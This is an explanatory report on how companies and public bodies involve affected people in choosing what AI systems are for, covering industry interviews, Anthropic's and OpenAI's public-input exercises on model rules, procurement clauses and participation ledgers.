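For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation, between spring 2022 and the following winter. The labs used participatory methods occasionally and had no common standards for them. They usually ran a quick consultation on an existing product, sometimes with lawyers or doctors and no members of the public. Some companies also cut the staff most likely to organise more extensive participation. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

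The interviewees all had an interest in participation, and several would not share details. Other people invited to take part declined, some because of burnout. The labs may therefore have done more than the report records. The report also describes a period before companies had set up much of their current work on "responsible AI", which aims to make systems fair, safe and open to scrutiny.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies that appeared by August 2025. Since 2023, researchers have documented more companies asking end users to test and audit systems, or to try to make them misbehave. This still tends to happen after the team has finished the core features, and UX researchers often mediate between users and developers. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority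 than other development work. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

Older studies often found that teams neglected fairness when they formulated a problem. Encouragingly, several from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for possible bias at that stage. Companies can evidently change what they do at the start of a project, though they seldom invite outsiders to take part.

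### Objectives handed down by management or a client

By the time developers hear of a project, a manager may have promised it to the board or signed a contract for it. A developer who then asks whether it should have a different purpose is asking the manager to go back on that commitment. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) describes a practitioner who was working on a tool for extracting details from leases and warned the client that it might produce details that were not in them. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project went ahead.

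In a survey of 28 practitioners, most said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. The survey is small, but the finding helps explain why objections from the people affected come too late. Without such a process, there is no meeting where anyone could raise them.

Kallina and colleagues propose clearer written guidance that employees can use to persuade their managers. They cite research on practitioners who did this with Google's People + AI Guidebook, a manual for product teams. A busy manager can dismiss an employee's suggestion to talk to job applicants first as just an opinion. An employee who shows that a recognised guide recommends this, and brings a plan with dates and costs, gives the manager a specific proposal to approve.

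This remedy suits managers who are indifferent or unsure, but it gives employees no power over a manager who has already decided. Kawakami and colleagues found that most toolkits start after that decision. Guidance would help more if it included a page on which teams state, before anyone approves a budget, who defined the problem, which other solutions the team considered, and what the people affected said about them.

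Companies can involve workers in defining a problem before choosing a technology. *Participatory AI: A Democratic Approach to Human-Centered AI* (2025) describes a project with quality-assurance workers at the LEGO Group, who measure parts and look for production errors. Before any technology was chosen, workplace visits, interviews and brainstorming led to the idea of an AI measuring aid and the discovery that nearly symmetrical parts caused most of the errors. The workers helped define the problem, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. This was a favourable case, since the workers and their employer both stood to gain from easier measuring and fewer mistakes.

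In *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026), academics interviewed a company's staff before choosing uses for generative AI. They asked which problems should come first and what worried people about AI. But they also asked where errors occurred "that AI could help reduce", which assumes AI is a remedy. Asking "Where do errors often occur, and why?" would have let staff suggest other remedies, such as better training or a clearer form.

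### Performance targets

Companies judge teams by measures such as launch dates and sales. Suppose a product manager has to launch a hiring tool by June, and job applicants explain in April that it looks for the wrong thing. Their feedback is useful, but acting on it would probably make the manager miss the deadline. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that such targets start at the top of the organisation and "trickle down", and wanted to fight harder for stakeholders' interests to be among them. A practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute that promoting participation works against a product team's incentives, because the team's goal is "to ship product".

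Often, nobody is responsible for the task either. Another practitioner described the question as "whose job is it?" UX researchers talk to users, and a policy team may talk to officials, so both can miss affected people who don't use the system.

The direct remedy is to change the targets and name someone who is responsible for meeting them. Deng and colleagues' review describes a precedent in which some companies made good documentation of model evaluations part of individual staff targets. This has kept people at a laborious task that they used to do only if they cared about it. Participation is harder to measure, because staff can meet a target of six workshops a year without listening to anyone who attends. A company could instead withhold a project's main budget until the manager has answered affected people's objections in writing, so that the manager would need those answers to launch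 on time.

### Findings that threaten revenue or careers

Managers have more reason to avoid asking a question the more important it is. A complaint about a system's purpose can end the project and ruin the manager's reputation for good judgement, whereas a complaint about a confusing button may take the team a day to fix.

Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with the company's commercial interests. Seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed the system should do. One said that people were "managing egos and careers". Another reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same interviewee had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that management cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation.

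The usual answer is a business case. Several of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees thought shareholders would most readily accept an argument based on benefits to the company, such as products that fit people's needs and a better reputation. Chappidi and Singh add an argument about avoided costs, based on 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI controversies. Of these, 77 were already in use, and criticism or resistance from stakeholders contributed to about half of the decisions to abandon a system. A manager may find early talks with stakeholders cheap compared with withdrawing a finished product.

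The database over-represents public scandals, so these proportions do not describe AI projects in general. But Chappidi and Singh's own survey also suggests that managers respond to costs. It collected 17 cases in which practitioners had abandoned a system or thought their organisation should have. Lack of resources was a factor in nine cases, and ethical concerns in three.

A business case protects people only as far as their displeasure costs the company money. CarCorp had a commercial reason to ask car dealers what they wanted, because the dealers paid for its leads. It had much less reason to ask borrowers with poor credit. The threat of bad publicity does not make up for this, because people can complain only if they know that a system has harmed them, and many patients scored by the US health software did not know it existed. An employee should use the business case where it applies,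 but a company that relies on it alone will tend to hear from its customers and miss the people on whom those customers use the system.

Career pressures require a different remedy. A company can ask its questions before anyone has staked a reputation on the answer, and it can send the findings to a senior person who did not propose the project. These steps make it easier for a researcher to report bad news, though they do not remove the commercial conflict.

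### Secrecy

Companies do not want competitors to learn about a product before its launch. One practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute that outside experts usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that whatever they work on becomes the company's intellectual property. A paid consultant may accept these terms, but a tenants' association can hardly work under them, because its representative has to ask the members what they think. A representative who has agreed not to discuss the product can give only a personal opinion.

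Secrecy also stops companies from learning from each other. A practitioner said that people who organise participation do hard work with little support, and may then be "raked over the coals" in public for doing it badly. Some interviewees wondered whether it would be better to do nothing. The institute suggests more trials in public view and a forum where practitioners could discuss their attempts, including failures. This could reduce the fear of going first, though a company will probably still keep quiet about anything that gives it an advantage.

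Some companies have consulted the public on broad questions. In 2019, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts ran a citizens' jury of fewer than 30 people on algorithmic decision-making. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together several thousand people from more than 30 countries to discuss proposals for dealing with bullying and harassment on Meta's services. Neither exercise dealt with the purpose of a particular new product. An adviser to Meta's project also said participants could have had more power to decide.

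Much of what a company needs to protect has little to do with the objective:

| Subject | What a company can reasonably keep closed | What it can still discuss |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced product | Its design, price and launch date | The problem it is meant to solve, and other ways to solve it |
| A model that detects fraud | The exact signals and threshold, which would help people evade it | Its purpose, the kinds of data it uses and the harm done by each kind of error |
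| Training data | Personal records | What the records count as success, and whom they leave out |
| A supplier's software | Its code | The quantity it predicts, and why the supplier chose it |

If the purpose of a system is a trade secret, the company can still ask people about the problem the system is meant to solve. A firm with an idea for a hiring tool could ask job applicants what goes wrong when they apply for work, without mentioning the tool. Later it could show the proposal to a few representatives under a confidentiality agreement that ends on the launch date and lets them consult a named group before then, so that they can still do their job.

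### Deadlines and cost

The team pays for participation out of its own budget, but the savings may appear years later in another department or go to people outside the company. Practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute that fast product cycles left little room for work beyond the product. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a developer of public-sector AI tools who asked for longer timelines, because checking a team's assumptions about a service takes many conversations with the people who run it.

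Payments to participants are a small part of the cost. At the GovAI Coalition's rates, two sessions with each of three groups come to $5,700, including the payments to partner organisations. If a development team that costs $150,000 a month waits a month for the results, the delay costs about 26 times as much. Companies can avoid this cost by holding the sessions while the project is still a proposal, before it has a team. This needs a small budget that does not depend on the project's approval, which many companies would have to create.

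Some practitioners save time by shortening the process. One told Delgado and colleagues that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token session can exploit the people who attend and replace more serious participation. Two hours is long enough for a group of caseworkers to say which of three problems a company should tackle, but even a well-run session is of little use for discussing the purpose of a finished product.

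Other teams save time by consulting stand-ins instead of the intended users. The same practitioner recruited colleagues who shared a background with those users, but admitted that employees of a technology company could be "strange in different ways". Such colleagues can catch obvious mistakes, but because the company pays them, they are badly placed to tell it that a product should not exist.

### Suppliers far from the people affected

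In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 35% of the systems were built for a customer's internal use. The developers of such a system deal with the customer's managers and may never meet an employee who will use it, let alone anyone it will score. The customer holds these people's contact details, and privacy law may prevent it from sharing them. If people object to the system's purpose, the supplier and the customer can each blame the other, because the customer ordered the system and the supplier designed it. The developer of a general-purpose model may not even know who its customers will be.

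Intermediaries can help developers talk with the communities their systems affect. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was developing an AI tool for farmers. The farmers feared that it would disrupt the way they worked. Agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers, helped the researcher start talking with them. The researcher then asked the farmers what they needed before building the model, and went back to them for feedback.

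Procurement conditions are a stronger remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that governments could require a minimum level of public participation in the AI systems they buy. Suppliers would then have to involve people to win the contract, so commercial pressure would favour participation. Such a condition must name the decision it covers, because a supplier could satisfy "The supplier shall engage stakeholders" with a usability test in the final month.

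Buyers are better placed than suppliers to start joint objective-setting because they already deal with the people affected. A welfare office could discuss the problem with applicants and caseworkers before it invites bids. If they still wanted a system, the office could include the agreed purpose, the forbidden uses and the most serious kinds of error in the tender. Suppliers would then compete to meet an objective that the people affected had helped to set. This works best for custom-made systems, since the buyer of a finished product can only ask why the supplier chose its target, negotiate a change or choose another product.

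A buyer may also be unable to insist on joint objective-setting. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes keeping records of participation that a contract can refer to. It includes a plan to interview procurement staff, community organisers and engineers, partly about where enforcement would fail. The possible reasons it lists are misaligned incentives, missing authority, dependence on one supplier and privacy rules. These are hypotheses to test, but dependence on one supplier is a plausible obstacle because, for example, a hospital that would need two years to replace its software cannot credibly threaten to leave.

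Joint objective-setting is harder to achieve with private buyers than with governments. A government may want to protect the people it serves, or at least to keep their votes, but an employer that buys software to reject job applications has little reason to write conditions on behalf of the rejected applicants.

### What companies can say in their defence

If participants set an unprofitable objective, the company loses the money, not the participants, and its directors have to answer for how it was spent. One practitioner at a large company told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the firm was accountable to its shareholders and customers, and that even its "lukewarm" attempts at participation were a step forward. The law also limits what participants can decide. For example, a medical device maker cannot let a workshop vote to skip a required safety test.

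These are good reasons for a company to keep the final decision about whether to invest. For products that people can decline to use, they are also enough to justify ordinary user research.

The defence is weaker when the system makes or influences decisions about people who cannot refuse it. If tenant-screening software wrongly rejects a family, they may lose a home, while the vendor's shareholders risk their investment. The company can still decide whether to sell the software, provided that it consults tenants while it can still choose a different target and, if it keeps the original one, tells them why.

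### A duty to report how the objective was agreed

Kallina and colleagues recommend that the law require an impact assessment for such systems at the very start of a project. The company would have to report how it identified the objective and agreed it with affected communities, including how people at particular risk were able to shape it. The EU AI Act's fundamental rights assessment comes later and does not require anyone to consult those communities.

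A reporting duty would apply even if the people affected had no value to the company as customers. It would also help employees, who could tell a reluctant manager that the company will have to file a report. The duty need not transfer any decision power. A company could report that it had consulted nobody, but it would have to sign that statement and explain it.

In the survey, respondents who worked on systems for regulated industries involved their legal team much more often than others did (34 of 58, against 18 of 62). They also involved affected non-users more often (ten of 58, against three of 62), but that difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons the researchers made. Current regulation clearly brings in lawyers, but it is uncertain whether it brings in anyone else, and the survey did not test a duty of the kind that Kallina and colleagues propose.

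There is some reason to expect companies to treat a report on their objectives as a formality. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws apply. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Similarly, a company could have its lawyers write a paragraph about "extensive engagement". The form should therefore ask for details that are hard to make up afterwards, such as the date of the first meeting, the project's purpose before and after the engagement, and each recommendation the company rejected.

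Kallina and colleagues want separate terms for consulting experts and involving affected communities, because companies now describe both as stakeholder involvement. On a form with a separate line for each, a firm that had spoken to six doctors but no patients would have to leave the line for affected communities blank.

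## Objectives for general-purpose models

A company can list the communities it consulted about a hiring tool because it knows what the tool is for. This is much harder with a *general-purpose model*, which a developer trains for many uses without knowing most of them. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the most familiar examples. A hospital, a school, a welfare office and a landlord who wants to screen tenants may all adapt the same model.

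The developer of a general-purpose model has no single problem for people to define, and the people affected could be almost anyone. By the time a welfare office has a specific use for the model, the developer has already made many choices that matter to applicants. The training text largely determines which languages the model handles well, and further training has taught it which requests to refuse. The office cannot change these choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly concluded from its interviews about commercial labs that public participation is hard to organise for a system with no clear use.

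### The participatory ceiling

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that general-purpose models have a *participatory ceiling*, an inherent limit on how far affected communities can shape them. They reviewed how developers and researchers had sought outside input, and sorted these efforts by Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation (consult, include, collaborate and own).

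One of the main methods is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Crowd-workers or contractors compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind of answers the workers prefer. Suresh and colleagues class this as consultation in every respect, since the workers can only rank answers and the developer decides what the ranking is for. Holding public votes on a model's rules and inviting outside experts to probe a model for faults did slightly better, but neither went beyond the second mode.

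Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling on participation. The first is that a few wealthy companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share that control. They answer to shareholders, deny liability for what others do with their products, and fear that an advisory board could criticise them in public. The second is that whoever trains such a model has to make central decisions for everyone. This would also be true of a university or an open-source community, so a different owner would not remove the problem.

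The other reason is that participatory design depends on what people know about their own work and lives. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a high-school teacher, who can describe how a tutoring program for their own classroom would affect particular lessons and pupils. If the teacher is instead asked whether a language model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions, they have to imagine situations in which the difference might matter.

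New laws could give companies a reason to share control, but the teacher would still have to judge abstract principles without a particular classroom in mind. Some decisions about a general-purpose model do not depend on local knowledge. A novelist can have an informed opinion on whether developers may train on novels without paying, and a citizen on whether they should sell to armies. Legislatures decide questions of that kind for whole populations, so democratic control is still possible even though the ceiling limits what workshops can achieve.

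### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues propose involving people at three levels. The *foundation* is the base model. The *surface* is a particular use, such as a note-taking program in one clinic. The *subfloor* lies between them and serves a whole field, such as health care or journalism. It might consist of shared data, tests, rules or a further-trained model. A non-profit, a union or a local government could own it.

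For the clinic, the subfloor could be a group of patient organisations. A program that transcribes consultations has to work for many accents and dialects, and a single clinic would have too few recordings to test it on all of them. The organisations could pool recordings, train a shared speech model, and list the risks that matter to each community. They might, for example, ask Black midwives which errors would endanger mothers. Each clinic would then decide with its own patients and staff whether to use the program.

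A subfloor could also help people put pressure on the developer. An individual journalist is unlikely to stop a company from training on their articles, but a media union could demand payment on behalf of all its members. In finance, Suresh and colleagues suggest a hotline and regular spot checks to find out whether fraud software is wrongly blocking some groups' card payments. An industry standards council could then turn the findings into guidance for its members.

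These three cases are hypothetical, though each draws on discussions with an expert in the field. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who would be responsible if a fault in the base model caused harm in a clinic. A subfloor that covered something as broad as the English language would bring back the problem of central control. It is also uncertain who would do the work, since small community groups already struggle to staff meetings. The GovAI Coalition's shared templates for public agencies show that part of the idea is practical, but sharing forms takes far fewer resources than collecting speech data or testing models.

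### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a method called *Constitutional AI*. The developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and trains the model to prefer answers that fit them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to shape AI.

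A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the request to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform for large discussions, and could add their own after 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

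The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and any they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. A participant who wanted this was asking for a different product, and the exercise did not allow for such requests.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in one group by the probability in the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That would have just missed the cut-off of 0.723, which the researchers chose so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Multiplying prevents the larger group from outvoting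 the smaller one, but it also excludes any principle on which the groups seriously differ.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what the model should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

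| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores, best known from chess, turn the results of one-to-one comparisons into a ranking. The difference in helpfulness could be due to chance. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, although Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent in their summary. The gap is small in practice, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

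The public model's answers to opinion survey questions were less like Americans' answers, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial assistant doesn't answer such questions as its users would. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model behaves as the public wants by checking whether it shares the public's opinions.

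Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. They also did not ask participants what should happen when principles conflict, and left those trade-offs to the model. The high level of agreement is less impressive as a result, because most people will accept that an AI should be respectful but begin to disagree when respect for one person means withholding information from another.

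With its Claude 3 models, Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the ten winners learned. Many found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. One team produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported. But a few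 people in each of its sessions thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

The grants paid for methods, and OpenAI said it would form a team to build a system for using public input in its models. Suresh and colleagues point out that many such projects give no explicit guidance on how a developer should use the results.

The new team's main exercise concerned the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. Ranking answers avoids part of the ceiling problem, because a particular answer is easier to judge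 than an abstract principle.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches the participants' views, since OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

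Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political material for a broad audience, regardless of politician or party. Many participants also wanted political material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it could allow large-scale political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

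OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements in the 12 September 2025 Model Spec that were based on this exercise. The notes on three later updates, the last in August 2026, mention no new public consultation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal* as a dataset covering 986 prompts. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, but Hitzig and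 colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. The criteria's main advantage is that anyone can read them and argue with them. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's.

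### Anthropic's talks with religious and philosophical groups

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors as authors, and acknowledges external reviewers. In March Anthropic met Christian leaders. An attendee told Business Report (2026) that this was the first of a series of gatherings with religious and philosophical traditions. The Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen such meetings. Some participants received bound copies of the constitution, which several thought resembled scripture.

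Anthropic says the work is at an early stage and hopes it "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviour it tests. This commits Anthropic to much less than a rule for turning votes into principles would. But people who meet for a long conversation can explain why they hold a view and raise questions that nobody put on a ballot. Scientific American notes that the field has no agreed method for this work and, until recently, had little outside input.

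### Influence over behaviour and influence over purpose

| Exercise | What it changed | What the company had already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Produced a research model; one principle later entered Claude's constitution | That the product was a chatbot, and how to train it |
| OpenAI's grants | Produced methods and code | That the subject was rules for AI behaviour |
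| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec | Led to some changes in the Model Spec | The prompts, the answers to rank, and who would make the final decision |
| Anthropic's talks | May inform the constitution, training and tests | That Claude would exist and have a constitution |

Participants in these exercises had some influence over how a model behaves, but the companies decided whether to build it, why, and for whom. Suresh and colleagues found that some public-input projects addressed deployment or acceptable uses, but nothing required a developer to act on the results.

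The reasons companies give also concern model behaviour. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls public input into model behaviour crucial because generative AI will affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. The same argument would support giving the public a say in whether companies build the models and for whom.

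OpenAI has a reasonable case for reviewing participants' recommendations, because someone who ranks four answers to one political question does not see what would happen if a campaign sent a million tailored messages. But OpenAI could have explained that danger to the participants and asked them again, and it acknowledges that more consequential changes need more deliberation.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with public constitutions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, objects that Anthropic's experiment amounted to a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a statement needed support in both opinion groups, though a principle would still have applied to users who had voted against it. Suresh and colleagues object instead that the developers dropped principles on controversial questions, such as whether individual or collective good should come first.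 Both objections arise because a single set of rules for everyone must either override a disagreement or avoid it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, makes a broader criticism of Claude's constitution. It argues that the constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes that people can understand and debate stated principles more easily than the hidden choices of crowd-workers. But a written constitution does not by itself give its critics any power to change it.

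### What an organisation that adapts a model can still open

A welfare office that buys access to a language model cannot change how the developer trained it, but it knows what its applicants and caseworkers need. Suresh and colleagues argue that people in settings like this can help define the problem, collect and label data, test the tool, design ways to challenge its mistakes, and refuse it.

The first decision to share with applicants and caseworkers is what the model will be used for. The same model could help applicants complete their forms, find residents who have never claimed what they are owed, or search applications for signs of fraud. Switching between these purposes may take little more than new instructions, so applicants and caseworkers can try several before choosing. Amsterdam could not do this with Smart Check, which took years to build for one purpose. But a manager can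 turn a form-filling assistant into a fraud detector just as easily, without needing a new budget that would alert others. The group should therefore write down which purposes it rules out, and the office should agree to consult the group before adding a new one.

Organisations usually steer a language model with a *system prompt*, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The instructions are in ordinary language, so applicants can read and edit them. An applicant might propose that the assistant explain how a new partner affects a person's benefit before asking whether they have a partner. A caseworker might object that this would encourage people to hide a partner. The two would be disagreeing about whether the assistant serves the applicant or the office, and they should settle that before they finish the wording.

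The group also needs to know which instructions the developer will not allow. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, some rules hold in every conversation and override instructions from organisations that build on the model. Customers may dislike such rules. Business Report quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, complaining that Anthropic had a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution". A welfare office has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so it should test its most important instructions before it buys.

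Access to data is largely the office's decision. An assistant that explains published benefit rules needs no personal records, while one that fills in forms may need an applicant's whole file. *ONION* (Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes a way to decide what a system should record and reports on three workshops that tried it on systems in Ukraine. Participants describe their needs in their own words, then sketch the people, things and relationships involved. Experts turn the sketches into a draft diagram, and participants check that it reflects what they meant before a technical specialist reviews the final version. In a welfare office, applicants could use the diagram to object to recording an item, such as the reason someone lost a job. They should also ask who can read their conversations with the assistant and whether the developer may train on them.

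The developer's test scores won't show whether the assistant explains local benefit rules correctly to someone who writes in Turkish. Applicants and caseworkers can supply real questions and rate criteria for the answers, as in the OpenAI study. Suppose applicants give "warn people about possible deductions" an average of 9 and caseworkers give it −3. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is 3, which looks like mild approval even though the groups seriously disagree. The office should therefore report the groups separately.

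It must also repeat the tests whenever the model changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and another model, o3, in 90. Staff who relied on either model would have had until its removal to check whether the replacement still did what they and the applicants had agreed it should do.

Finally, the group can recommend using no model at all, and individuals can decline to use one that the office adopts. In Suresh and colleagues' clinic example, patients can refuse to let the program listen to a consultation. The right to refuse is of little use to an applicant if the alternative is a three-week wait for a phone call, so the office has to keep enough staff to help people who say no. Because the office isn't building its own model, deciding against using one costs it little, provided it consults the group before signing a long contract or cutting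 the staff who answer the phones.

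## Making the agreement binding and checking whether it was kept

A welfare office can agree with applicants on the purpose of its AI assistant, then quietly add a second one a year later. Marine Collins Ragnet (2026) describes the wider problem in *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The post draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, and reports that even highly participatory processes often break down once a system launches, with control returning to whoever built or commissioned it.

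Collins Ragnet does not count such cases, so this is a practitioner's observation rather than a measured rate. But it fits how organisations run AI systems. They retrain models on new data, install updates and extend systems to new places, and each step involves decisions that the original workshops never covered.

Collins Ragnet's own projects try to keep communities in charge after launch. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is building a system for reporting crises by voice. Community councils are to oversee its data, model updates and deployment. In the Philippines, the team is working with Kalinga State University on a collection of Indigenous knowledge. The communities the knowledge comes from would control how others digitise and use it.

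Both are early, expensive experiments. Collins Ragnet reports that in Malawi, travel, translation and payments for council meetings exceed typical AI development budgets. A council may also be too slow in an emergency, although some decisions that seem urgent to technical staff are not. The council could agree in advance which changes staff may make immediately, such as adding a flooded district, and review each one afterwards.

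### Records and ledgers

The easiest way to hold a developer to an objective is to keep a decision record, which lists the agreed purpose, target, measures and forbidden uses, with a date and a name beside each decision. OpenAI's account of its Model Spec survey, which gives reasons for rejecting some proposals, is a partial example. Outsiders can use such a record to embarrass an organisation that breaks its word, but not to compel it to comply. Embarrassment may be enough to hold an elected city government to its promises, but it is a weak threat to a company that never deals with the people its product scores.

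Rashid Mushkani proposes a more demanding kind of record, the *participation ledger*, in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. The ledger links each contribution to the change it prompted and to a test that developers can run again on later versions. In Mushkani's invented example, residents notice that AI-generated pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator enters the complaint in the ledger, along with the terms of consent and payment. The developers change the system and write a test made up of fixed prompts and the residents' scoring rules.

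The first version passes, but a later update fails. A *steward*, who acts for the community, then issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the system passes again. The residents whose test caught the fault earn a credit, which the organisation can turn into payment.

The cards that participants marked for the household tool could become such a test. An update would fail if the tool no longer found the tenant with an empty prepayment meter, even if its overall accuracy had improved.

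Each ledger entry carries a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents, which makes later tampering detectable. A hash can't reveal omissions, though, so a developer could log a change but leave out the objection behind it. Mushkani suggests that stewards co-sign changes or hold back any release without a linked test. The ledger could also help an organisation identify its critics, so contributors can use pseudonyms and the organisation can store sensitive details elsewhere.

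Nobody has yet reported a long-term trial. Mushkani instead checked the public documents of four urban AI projects for five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Full details | Partial details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Who took part in which role | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What people consented to | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What the project paid | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Which contribution led to which change | 0 | 3 | 1 |

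Mushkani co-wrote papers on three of the four projects, so he had no obvious reason to make them look bad. The project teams may have kept better records in private, but an outsider could not have traced a resident's comment to a change in any of the projects.

A voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it. The ledger is legally binding only if a contract or a law makes it so.

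### Contracts, works councils and collective agreements

Mushkani's template clause for public buyers requires the supplier to hand over the ledger's records with every release and major update. Failure to do so counts as a material breach. The clause is a proposal, but cities already write terms for AI into contracts. Amsterdam, for example, developed standard clauses that require suppliers to explain an algorithm's purpose and the main choices behind it. The European Commission's model clauses for buying AI later built on them.

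The buyer enforces these terms, and participants usually can't because they have not signed the contract. If the city and its supplier want to change a system's purpose, they can amend the contract without asking anyone else. To prevent this, the contract can require the written consent of a named community organisation before anyone changes the target or adds a use. The contract can also give that organisation the right to enforce this term, where the law permits.

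Contracts can also require a city to reconsider whether to keep using an AI system. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI and public space in Montréal, argues that cities should periodically recommission AI systems, and includes update and sunset clauses among the rules for buying them. Under a sunset clause, permission to use a system ends on a fixed date unless the city renews it. The supplier then has to justify continued use, instead of residents having to argue for ending it.

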